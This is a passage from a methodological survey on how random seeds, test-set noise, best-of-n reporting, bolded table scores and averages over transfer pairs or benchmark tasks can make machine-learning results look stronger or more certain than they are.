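Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, found even larger instability. They trained each model with 100 seeds on three text classification tasks. They also estimated test-set variation by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new test sets from the original one with replacement. BERT's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of financial news had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across seeds and 0.5 points under the bootstrap. For XLNet, another language model, the standard deviations were 10.0 and 1.1 points.

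The instability depended on the model and the measure. T5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions varied by 1.6 points across seeds and 1.2 under the bootstrap. On a fake-news task, BERT's accuracy varied less across seeds than under the bootstrap, but its F1-score varied more than twice as much across seeds. The F1-score combines how many of the relevant cases a model finds with how many of the cases it flags are correct. Yuan and Zobel used common settings and avoided tuning each model to the data, so some of the instability might disappear with more careful training. Earlier work that Jordan cites found that BERT-Large became more stable when the learning rate was warmed up and training ran longer at a lower rate.

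### Shifted test data and domain adaptation

Jordan's other exception is test data that differs from the training data. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on four further datasets and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on each:

| Test data | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (the re-test by Recht and colleagues) | 0.071 |
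| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

Networks that are almost equally good at ordinary photographs can differ noticeably on sketches. A seed that does well on one kind of shifted data isn't generally better on others. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, though it was weakly correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already reported this pattern in several fields. In one example, two networks that predicted kidney injury from health records differed only in their seed. When conditions were altered, many of the decisions that changed did so in only one of the two networks.

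Model variance might also be large in domain adaptation, where the test data is shifted too. This is an inference from Jordan's result, which doesn't cover adapted models. Jordan's networks never trained on the shifted data, and training on target images may make different runs more alike. Starting every run from the same pretrained backbone may have the same effect. Jordan cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues in which shifts of this kind cause more variation between runs when the networks aren't pretrained.

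Measurements are mixed on whether results vary more between seeds when the test data are shifted or the model is adapted. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally shifted test data, reports an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data (leaving out two datasets), and calls them comparable. Its models had several training domains and a shifted validation set, which may have helped keep the variation on shifted data low. *UBR²S* (2021) reports that its source-only network fluctuated more across three seeds than the adapted one, which varied by 0.3 points on one VisDA target and 0.1 on the other. *COSMO* (2026) adapted the image-and-text model CLIP to all twelve Office-Home pairs with three seeds and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.37 points.

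Other adaptation methods vary much more between seeds. *Key Design Choices in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) re-ran methods that adapt without access to the source images, using five seeds on Office-31 and Office-Home. Gaps between methods were often smaller than the standard deviations, so the paper questions rankings based on single runs.

*A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) studied the case where the target contains only some of the source's categories. On Art→Product, the method M-POT had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three seeds, even with oracle selection. With weaker selection rules, the method BA3US had standard deviations above 10 points on several tasks.

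These figures are spreads of test scores, so they mix model variance with test-set noise, but very large spreads can still be informative. Since $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is never more than one quarter, independent errors can't produce a standard deviation above $50/\sqrt{n}$ points. They could produce a spread of 3.3 points only on a test set of fewer than 230 images, and the Product domain has at least 38 images in every category. M-POT's runs therefore probably differed in quality, although three runs give only a rough standard deviation. *COSMO*'s spreads are too small for this check to show whether they come from the models or from test-set noise.

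### Risky uses of seeds

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined how language researchers use seeds. Bethard considers it safe to try several seeds and keep the best model on validation data, to combine models trained with different seeds, or to measure how sensitive a method is to its seed. Bethard calls it risky to train with one fixed seed or to compare methods by varying only the seed.

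Bethard examined 85 articles from 2015 to 2021 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language research, and found risky uses of random seeds in 48, with 24 of each kind. The search covered only articles containing the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". Bethard thinks it missed many papers that used one seed without mentioning it.

Authors often fix a seed to make their results reproducible. Bethard objects that some software gives different results even with the same seed, and that a method may perform below its potential if authors don't tune the seed as they would any other setting. Jordan's results support tuning the seed for BERT-Large but not for standard CIFAR-10 training, where a seed that did better on one set of images had almost no advantage on another.

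Using the same seed for two methods also doesn't make chance affect them in the same way. Jordan trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with the same seed, but multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Almost any change to a method alters training more than this change to one weight. Giving both methods the same seed probably does little to make a comparison more precise, although giving them the same data split still can.

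Bethard objects to comparing methods over seeds alone because all the other settings stay fixed, so the runs cover only a small part of what each method can do. For similar reasons, Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the search for settings. Runs that vary only the seed can still support a narrower claim about how two methods compare at particular settings.

### Training seeds and evaluation seeds in language models

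A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer every time for the same image. A language model usually generates words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Changing the evaluation seed can therefore change a language model's answers without changing the model, whereas changing the training seed produces a different model.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. One of their tests was AIME'24, which has 30 competition mathematics problems worth 3.3 points each. They reported a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the range between the lowest and highest scores, since independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main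 table, based on ten seeds, the largest standard deviation for AIME'24 is 8.9 points.

Noise this large can hide most published gains or produce false gains of the same size. The developers of OpenRS had trained three models by reinforcement learning, starting from R1-Distill, and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. With ten evaluation seeds, R1-Distill scored 28.7 on AIME'24 and the OpenRS models scored 28.9, 29.7 and 31.3, and none of these gains was significant. DeepScaleR, another model trained from R1-Distill, scored 37.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests.

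Averaging many answers per question makes the score much steadier. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers to each AIME 2024 question, and the standard deviation between repeated evaluations fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points. Dividing a single-answer standard deviation of 5 points by $\sqrt{32}$ gives a similar figure, about 0.9 points.

But no number of answers makes 30 questions into a large sample. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of test noise for this reason. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up:

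$$\text{total variance}=\text{data variance}+\text{prediction variance}.$$

Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger when both models answered the same questions. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Researchers comparing two models on the same questions can therefore detect smaller gaps by averaging more answers to each question, but only until data noise becomes the main source of error.

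Evaluating one model repeatedly doesn't show how much its score would change if its developers trained it again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training with two other seeds. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling of answers did not contribute to the spread. The largest effect the researchers had planned to interpret was 6.3 points, which is smaller than the range between seeds, and they withdrew five conclusions.

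They describe training variation as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points for a test of this size, which seems to compare the range across runs with the margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the training standard deviation is 2.5 times that. Neither ratio is precise, because with only three runs the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The experiment also covered only one model family.

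The low score almost certainly reflected a real difference between models. The weaker model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic problems fell by about 20 points. The models otherwise behaved similarly. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The same set of seeds can therefore differ greatly on one measure and hardly at all on another.

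Other comparisons differ on whether training or evaluation seeds matter more. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and evaluated each trained model with 10 sampling seeds. On FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, the standard deviation was 0.438 between trained models and 0.137 between evaluations of one model. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.3 points, no larger than the typical variation between evaluations.

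Wang compared pairs of language models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than chance would produce on NQ, a question-answering test, but less common on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Whether seeds matter can therefore depend on the benchmark.

### What would settle the question for a benchmark

To find out for a particular benchmark, a researcher can train one method many times, record which test images each network gets wrong, and use Jordan's estimator to separate model variance from test-set noise. The estimator needs no new images, but it does need the per-image errors, which a table of final scores doesn't include.

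Researchers need more runs to detect smaller model variance. If model variance is as large as test-set noise, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 85% of the time with 30 runs. They would need several thousand runs to detect model variance as small as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, where it was about 5% of the noise.

Thirty runs are feasible on Office-31, since Musgrave and colleagues trained more than 100 networks for each method and transfer pair. A full test would also retrain the source-only network with a new seed each time, which they did not do, so that the repeats include any variation from the source stage. It would have to cover several methods, since *COSMO* and M-POT suggest that the answer differs between methods.

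Differences between seeds are easier to interpret when the test set is very large. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) scored language models on 600,000 reviews, so test-set noise was negligible and nearly all the spread came from training. It compared BERT with XLM-RoBERTa over 50 seeds that also changed the training data. With 3,000 training examples, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in most individual comparisons, but BERT had the better mean because a few of XLM-RoBERTa's runs failed. A mean and standard deviation alone would not show this, so authors should also report how often training fails.

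For models that respond at random, researchers need several training seeds, the same test items for each trained model, and repeated evaluations of each item. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses this design to compare two kinds of network on small grid-world games. The variance of one training run's score is

$$V=\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{item}}}{n_{\text{items}}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_{\text{items}}\,n_{\text{repeats}}}.$$

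Here $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is model variance, and more testing can't reduce it. The seed-by-item term arises because some items, like the borderline images in Jordan's experiment, are easier for one trained model than for another. This term shrinks as the test gets longer. Repeated evaluations shrink only the last term. Once researchers have estimated the three terms, they can decide whether to spend their budget on more training runs, more test items or more repeats.

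Few groups can afford to train a large language model from scratch even twice. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide ten runs at each of five model sizes, but the largest has only 410 million parameters. For larger models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute than training the model several times. Those checkpoints all share one seed, so they can't show whether that run was unusually good or bad from the start.

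## Does the bolded score identify the best method?

Bold type marks the largest number in a column. Readers usually take it to mark the best method, the one that would score highest again with new seeds and new test images. The bolded method may not be the best, because when several scores are noisy, the largest probably leads partly by luck. Authors also choose which runs, competing methods and datasets to report, and those choices can favour their own method.

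### How much luck the top score contains

Suppose the $n$ methods in a table are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The top score lies below a given value only if all $n$ scores do. In units of $\sigma$ above the common mean, the expected top score is therefore

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

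where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. A similar integral gives the expected second-best score.

| Equally good methods | Top score above the common mean | Lead over the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56\sigma$ | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 5 | $1.16\sigma$ | $0.67\sigma$ |
| 10 | $1.54\sigma$ | $0.54\sigma$ |
| 30 | $2.04\sigma$ | $0.43\sigma$ |

Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If ten methods with the same true accuracy are each run once with that much noise, the highest score is on average 0.31 points above the true accuracy and 0.11 points above the second-highest score. Adding more methods to the table raises the highest score further on average but narrows its lead, because more scores fall near the top.

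If ten methods are equally good, each has a one-in-ten chance of getting the best score in any given column. Over six columns with independent noise, each has a 47% chance of getting at least one bold score. Coming first on a single transfer pair is therefore weak evidence that a method is better than the others.

Only noise that differs between methods matters here, because an easy set of test images raises the scores in every row. The effect also nearly disappears when one method is far ahead, because that method would come first even without luck.

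In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top scores on 14 language model benchmarks are inflated. They drew a smaller set of tasks at random from each benchmark, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over thousands of draws and rescaled it to the full number of tasks.

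In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%. Luck inflated that score by an estimated 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may still reflect real improvements, because luck also inflated the earlier records.

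The inflation ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a part of LiveBench with 50 tasks. As a check, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for how scores would vary if the models answered the same tasks again.

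### Reporting the best of several runs

The same selection effect arises within a single row if researchers train a method several times and print only the best result. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, found that most papers on a popular reading-comprehension dataset did this without giving the number of runs. The expected best score rises with the number of runs, so a team with more computers can get a higher score from the same method. Replication can't refute such a result, because if one run scored 91, that remains true however many later runs score 89.

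Bajgar and colleagues still see a use for best scores, since practitioners often train several models and deploy the one that does best on validation data. They propose reporting the expected test score of the best of $n$ runs, with $n$ fixed in advance. A researcher trains $m \ge n$ models, sorts them from worst to best validation score, and takes a weighted average of their test scores $t_1,\dots,t_m$:

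$$\text{Boo}_n=\frac{1}{m^n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(j^n-(j-1)^n\bigr)\,t_j.$$

With ten runs and $n=5$, the model with the best validation score gets 41% of the weight, the second-best gets 26% and the third gets 16%. A team with ten runs and a team with forty can both report an expected best of five.

If the scores are normally distributed, the measure equals $\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,c_n$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between validation and test scores, and $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten). Picking the best run therefore helps only to the extent that validation scores predict test scores.

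Bajgar and colleagues trained a ResNet 74 times on the image dataset CIFAR-100 with fixed settings and found a correlation of only 0.10. This agrees with Jordan's finding that seeds that score well by luck on one set of images have hardly any advantage on new images. The middle half of the ResNet scores nevertheless spanned 0.98 points, more than the median gap of 0.86 between successive published results on that dataset.

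The correlation was 0.83 for a reading-comprehension model with randomly varied settings. Its expected test score rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with the best of five and 63.5% with the best of twenty. Authors who choose a model by its test score add the full $c_n\sigma$ to the printed score, even if that model is no better than the others.

Researchers have to agree on $n$ to use the measure. Its formula also assumes independent runs, so it doesn't suit a search in which each trial builds on earlier ones. For a user who can train only once, the mean is more relevant.

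### The chance of a false claim in medical imaging

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the runner-up in a published table is really as good as the winner. It covers 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI, a major medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation (outlining a structure such as an organ or tumour).

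More than 80% of the papers printed the top result in bold and claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was one percentage point of accuracy in classification and 0.01 in segmentation on the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

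Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers gave enough information for the main calculation. For each one, the team computed the probability, given the printed results, that the second-ranked method is at least as good as the first. In classification, this depends only on the images that exactly one of the two methods gets right. If the winner alone is right on $x_1$ images and the runner-up alone on $x_2$, and the prior is flat, the probability is

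$$P(\text{false claim})=\Pr\!\left[\text{Beta}(x_1+1,\;x_2+1)\le \tfrac12\right].$$

The Beta distribution describes what share of such disagreements the winner would win in the long run.

Papers don't print $x_1$ and $x_2$, so Christodoulou and colleagues assumed that both methods are right on 67% of images, the median from their own tests of five network designs on 12 medical tasks. When that figure was impossible given a paper's accuracies, they used the nearest possible value. For segmentation they used a t-distribution and assumed a correlation of 0.67 between the two methods' Dice scores, based on a public competition. They also estimated many of the standard deviations, because papers often left them out.

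| Chance that the claim is false | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The first row of the table counts a claim with a 6% chance of being false the same as one with a 45% chance, so the 86% figure for classification is not the share of claims that are false. The calculated chance can't exceed about 50% for a method that scored higher.

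The assumption about shared correct answers probably makes accurate methods look too uncertain. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images must both be right on at least 79% of them, so the assumed overlap rises from 67% to 79%, which implies that they never fail on the same image. Real networks tend to fail on the same images. The formula gives a 31% chance of a false claim here, but the chance would be 16% if both methods failed on the same 8% of images. A 16% chance is still well above 5%, but the first row of the table is more trustworthy than the second. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis with higher and lower overlaps and reached the same overall conclusion.

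### Adding the variation between training runs

Christodoulou and colleagues treated each method as one fixed trained model. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, extended the calculation to include differences between seeds. For segmentation, they replaced the squared standard error of the gap with

$$SE_{AB}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2,$$

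where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations of the two methods across seeds. They set both to 0.01, or one point, based on published values between 0.002 and 0.024. For classification, they added noise of the same size to the reported accuracies.

More test images shrink $SE_{AB}$ but leave the other two terms unchanged. Even with unlimited images, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A one-point lead would then have a 24% chance of being false, and it would take a lead of 2.3 points to bring that chance down to 5%. In simulations with finite test sets, Sanchez and colleagues found that authors need a lead of more than three points to be confident.

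Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that a one-point lead needs a test set at least eight times the median size in classification, and ten times in segmentation. If seeds matter as much as the extension assumes, researchers also have to train each method more than once. Averaging five runs per method would lower the 2.3-point limit to about 1.0.

The assumed seed variation is the weakest part of the extension. It comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test images, so much of it may be test-set noise rather than real differences between models. The formula would then count that noise twice and wrongly treat part of it as variation that a larger test set can't reduce. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chance of false claims on large test sets.

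### Why new methods nearly always come first

Noise makes bold scores unreliable, but authors' own methods get them more often than noise can explain. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports that 68 of 69 studies that proposed a method for unbalanced data ranked it first overall. The studies compared their proposal with a median of seven other methods. If all eight were equally good and nobody selected the results, the new method would come first in about nine of the 69 studies.

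The independent evidence doesn't fit well with steady progress as an explanation for this record. The reviewers re-ran SMOTE and nine simple variants on 42 tasks with two strong classifiers. They scored how well each classifier ranked the rare cases above the common ones, using two measures that run from 0 to 1. Each variant's median difference from SMOTE was at most 0.002 on both measures. The reviewers left out the more complicated methods, including the six with the largest published gains, so some of those could still be better than SMOTE.

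Selective publication could produce the record even if the winning methods were only lucky. If a method that is only as good as the others comes first one time in eight, and journals publish only winners, authors need an average of eight attempts per published paper. Eight isn't many, because an attempt can be a discarded version of the same method. The one exception had a preregistered protocol, which fits this explanation, but nobody can count the attempts that other authors left out.

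The evidence for unequal tuning is more direct. In 35 of the 71 experimental studies in the review, the authors chose their method's settings, or the amount of resampling, using results on the evaluation data. The share rose from 36% before 2010 to 54% since 2021. In one study, the authors chose from 294 configurations of their own method and two of SMOTE. When the reviewers re-implemented another method, FW-SMOTE, its published gain over SMOTE appeared only if they chose its settings on the test data. Of the studies since 2021, 83% included a significance test, but a test on data already used to choose settings can't separate the resulting bias from any real gain.

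Weak baselines have the same effect as a heavily tuned new method. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from graph-structured data. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method's score was significantly below a score that another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, the better score would have at least halved the method's distance from the best known result.

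These figures probably overstate the problem. The best of many published scores tends to be high partly by chance, so even a fair re-run will often fall short of it. A paper with many results also has many chances to include a low one, and Ritzert didn't correct for that.

The evidence that authors choose favourable datasets is weaker. Excluding ties, the proposed methods beat SMOTE in 75.3% of comparisons on modified or synthetic data and 80.1% on original data. If researchers altered datasets to suit their methods, the first figure should be higher than the second. Authors could still leave out original datasets on which their method did badly. In 43 papers with results for each dataset, 19% of the listed datasets had no row in the table that compared the new method with SMOTE.

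The choice of measure can matter more. The reviewers compared SMOTE with no resampling. SMOTE won 83.5% of the comparisons on G-mean, the most common measure in the field, but only 49.7% on ROC-AUC. G-mean combines a classifier's accuracy on the rare and common classes at one decision threshold. SMOTE makes the classifier predict the rare class more often, which raises G-mean even if the classifier is no better at telling the classes apart. Authors who report G-mean because it is the usual measure can therefore favour their method without intending to.

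### Other rules for bold type

Of the 71 SMOTE studies, 42 bold the best value but only 24 report standard deviations. Authors could choose which scores to bold in other ways. The table shows the results of four bolding rules for the average column of the four-row Office-31 example, with the Nemenyi test run on the methods' ranks.

| Rule | Methods in bold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number | MCC-DANN | A lucky lead looks like a secure one |
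| Every method the test can't distinguish from the best | MCC-DANN, DANN, IM | Small or noisy experiments produce more bold scores |
| Only a method significantly better than all others | None | Real gains go unmarked if the experiment is too small |
| No bold | None | Readers have to search each column for the best score |

Bolding every method that isn't clearly worse is more cautious than bolding one winner, but the bolded methods may still differ in performance. DANN and IM don't beat MCC-DANN on any of the six pairs, and their averages are 2.0 and 2.4 points lower, but six pairs are too few for the test to distinguish them from MCC-DANN. The rule can also reward authors for testing on fewer tasks, because that makes a method more likely to be bolded.

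The group of algorithms that are not significantly worse than the top one can be too large to be useful. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) describes a comparison in which this group included 28 of 36 algorithms. A more powerful test can shrink the group. On a benchmark of 20 models and 111 datasets, one test couldn't separate eight algorithms from the leader, AutoGluon, but the paper's method left AutoGluon as the only candidate for best.

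The size of the group also depends on how much certainty the authors require. Xu and colleagues put systems in the same tier if their ranges of plausible ranks share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier has 13 systems when the ranges cover 80% of the estimated rank probability and 29 when they cover 99%. They say that a tier means the order of its systems is unresolved, not that the systems are equally good.

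Bolding a score only when its lead is statistically significant prevents weak leads from standing out, but it can leave a benchmark as small as Office-31 with no bolded scores. A strict threshold also makes two nearly identical results look different when they fall on either side of it. Removing bold avoids that problem, but readers will still look for the largest number, and authors can still call it the state of the art in the text.

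Some papers mark the best score and use a second mark for scores that aren't clearly worse. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, prints the method with the best average in green and uses bold for methods that aren't significantly worse, based on Wilcoxon tests with a Holm correction. *Naive Automated Machine Learning* (2021) bolds the best score and underlines any other score that isn't significantly different from it or is less than 0.01 away. The 0.01 limit is a judgement about which gaps are too small to matter, which a significance test doesn't provide.

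The best compromise is probably to use two marks, one for the highest score and one for the other methods that the experiment did not rule out as the best. The caption should name the statistical test, the significance level and the sources of variation the test covers, because a method may be in the leading group when only the seed varies but not when the test images vary too.

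## What does an average over transfer pairs measure?

The average column of an Office-31 table gives a method's expected accuracy for a user who is equally likely to face any of the six transfer pairs. Few users are in that position. Authors still treat the highest average as the main sign of a better method, so it matters which pairs produce the lead and whether the method would still lead if the pairs were different.

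### Equal weights and equal points

For methods A and B and $M$ transfer pairs, the gap between the averages is the mean of the gaps on the single pairs:

$$\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta_m,$$

where $\delta_m$ is A's lead on pair $m$. Every pair has the same weight, however many images it contains. DSLR is much smaller than Amazon, so with per-image scoring each DSLR image affects the average nearly six times as much as each Amazon image. In the four-row example, DANN leads IM by 0.38 points. If each pair counted in proportion to the size of its target domain, the lead would be 0.57. Equal weights suit a researcher who is interested in kinds of transfer, and image weights suit someone with a mixed pile of photographs to label.

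A one-point gain also adds the same amount to the average at 70% accuracy as at 99%. DANN's 1.3-point gain over source-only on W→D removes 68% of the baseline's errors, while its 1.3-point gain over IM on W→A removes 5% of IM's. An author could compare ratios of error rates instead, but then the nearly perfect columns would dominate. DANN's error rate on W→D is 0.6%, and one more mistake on the 100 DSLR images that Musgrave and colleagues held back for testing would more than double it.

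### Two columns near the ceiling

Even the source-only baseline scores 91.3 on D→W and 98.1 on W→D, which leaves little room for improvement. Eleven methods in the full table average 86.5 or more. Their scores cover these ranges:

| | A→W | D→W | W→D | A→D | D→A | W→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 88.8 | 94.9 | 98.2 | 85.1 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Highest | 93.8 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
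| Range | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

GVB accounts for most of the range in scores on D→W. The other ten methods score within 0.8 points of one another, which corresponds to about one of the 159 held-out Webcam images.

The other four transfer pairs therefore determine most of the ranking. The thirty rows make 435 pairs of methods. By a count from the printed scores, leaving out D→W and W→D changes the order within only 11 of these, while leaving out A→W and A→D changes 39. The nearly perfect D→W and W→D columns can still change the order of methods with similar averages. GVB, for example, has a higher average than DANN on the other four transfer pairs but a lower one over all six.

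### DANN against IM, pair by pair

The gap between DANN and IM shows how much a small lead can depend on one column:

| | A→W | D→W | W→D | A→D | D→A | W→A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN minus IM | +4.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −2.9 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.38 |

DANN is ahead on only two pairs, and its lead in the average comes from A→W. Without that pair, IM would lead 86.2 to 85.7. If A→W counted half as much as each of the other pairs, the two methods would tie exactly.

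More runs might not settle which method has the higher average. In an appendix, Musgrave and colleagues list the standard deviation of each score over five runs. If the runs are independent, the 0.38-point lead has a standard error of 0.29 and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.9, which includes zero.

The gaps on A→W and A→D are large compared with this run-to-run variation, which gives them standard errors of 1.0 and 0.8. But every run used the same few test images. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of the images, the choice of test images would give the gap between two trained networks a standard error of about 2.5 points on A→W and 3.2 on A→D. DANN may really be better on one pair and IM on the other, or another sample of Webcam and DSLR pictures might shrink both gaps.

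*Vote'n'Rank* argues that a leading system may beat the others only on outlier tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much a ranking by averages can depend on task weights. They replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so the task counts for less in the average.

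For each of seven benchmarks, they searched for the mix of label noise that would change the ranking most. On OpenLLM, which averages six tasks as Office-31 does, one of the 100 models moved by about 45 places even when every task kept at least half of its true labels. This is a worst case, and an arbitrary set of weights would usually change the ranking less. Benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently were also more sensitive to the noise.

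### Six pairs but three test sets

Office-31 has six pairs but only three target domains, so each domain's test images are used in two columns. If the Webcam test images happen to suit DANN, it will do better on both A→W and D→W. Pairs also share sources. In Musgrave and colleagues' re-run, A→W and A→D start from the same network, trained only on Amazon images. Because there are only three domains, any two pairs share at least one.

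The scores reflect this overlap. Across the thirty rows, accuracy on D→A and accuracy on W→A have a correlation of 0.85. Some of that correlation comes from methods that do well or badly on every pair, but the second column still adds less information than a new target domain would.

Office-Home shows a similar pattern. IM beats DANN on ten of the dataset's twelve pairs and has the higher average, 67.1 to 65.7. DANN wins only on Art→Clipart and Real-World→Clipart, which use the same test images.

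If the gaps on $M$ pairs vary equally and have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as precise as the mean of

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent gaps. With a correlation of 0.3, six pairs are worth 2.4 independent ones and twelve are worth only 2.8. The true correlation for Office-31 is unknown, but adding more pairs from the same domains soon stops helping.

A cautious reader could average the two gaps for each target domain. DANN then leads by 0.5 points on Amazon and 2.1 on Webcam, and trails by 1.45 on DSLR, so it wins on two of the three targets despite winning only two of the six pairs. Three targets are too few for a sign test to reach significance. Even a method that won on all three would have a two-sided p-value of 0.25, whereas winning all six pairs would give 0.031 if the pairs were independent.

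### Three checks on a lead

In *Position*, Oh proposes three checks on whether a higher average supports a broader claim. In 2025, 20% to 41% of abstracts at six major AI conferences used the phrase "state of the art" or a variant. Oh argues that readers take the phrase to mean a gain that is large, consistent across tasks and stable, although a higher average does not establish any of these.

Suppose method A has the better average over $k$ tasks, and $\delta$ is its lead on each task. The checks are:

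- **Effect size:** the mean of the leads divided by their standard deviation across tasks. A fails if this is 0.2 or less.
- **Win rate:** the share of tasks on which A scores higher, with ties not counted as wins. A fails at 0.6 or less.
- **Breakdown point:** the smallest share of tasks whose removal would end A's lead. A fails at 0.2 or less.

A researcher finds the breakdown point by removing the tasks with A's largest leads, one at a time, until A is no longer ahead. Oh calls a comparison fragile if the leader fails at least one check.

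DANN's lead over IM on Office-31 fails all three, while IM's lead over DANN on Office-Home passes all three:

| Check | Threshold | DANN over IM, Office-31 | IM over DANN, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Win rate | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Breakdown point | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

On Office-31, the mean lead is 0.38, and the gaps across the six transfer pairs have a standard deviation of 2.47. Removing one pair can reverse which method leads. On Office-Home, reversing the order would require removing seven of the twelve pairs.

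### Fragile leads on ten leaderboards

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, using data available by the end of 2025. The leaderboards come from seven benchmarks, because Oh split TabArena into three kinds of task and scored the time-series benchmark TSFM-Bench in two ways. On each leaderboard, Oh compared every pair among the 20 models with the best averages, or among all 14 models for TSFM-Bench. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the leader failed.

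| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
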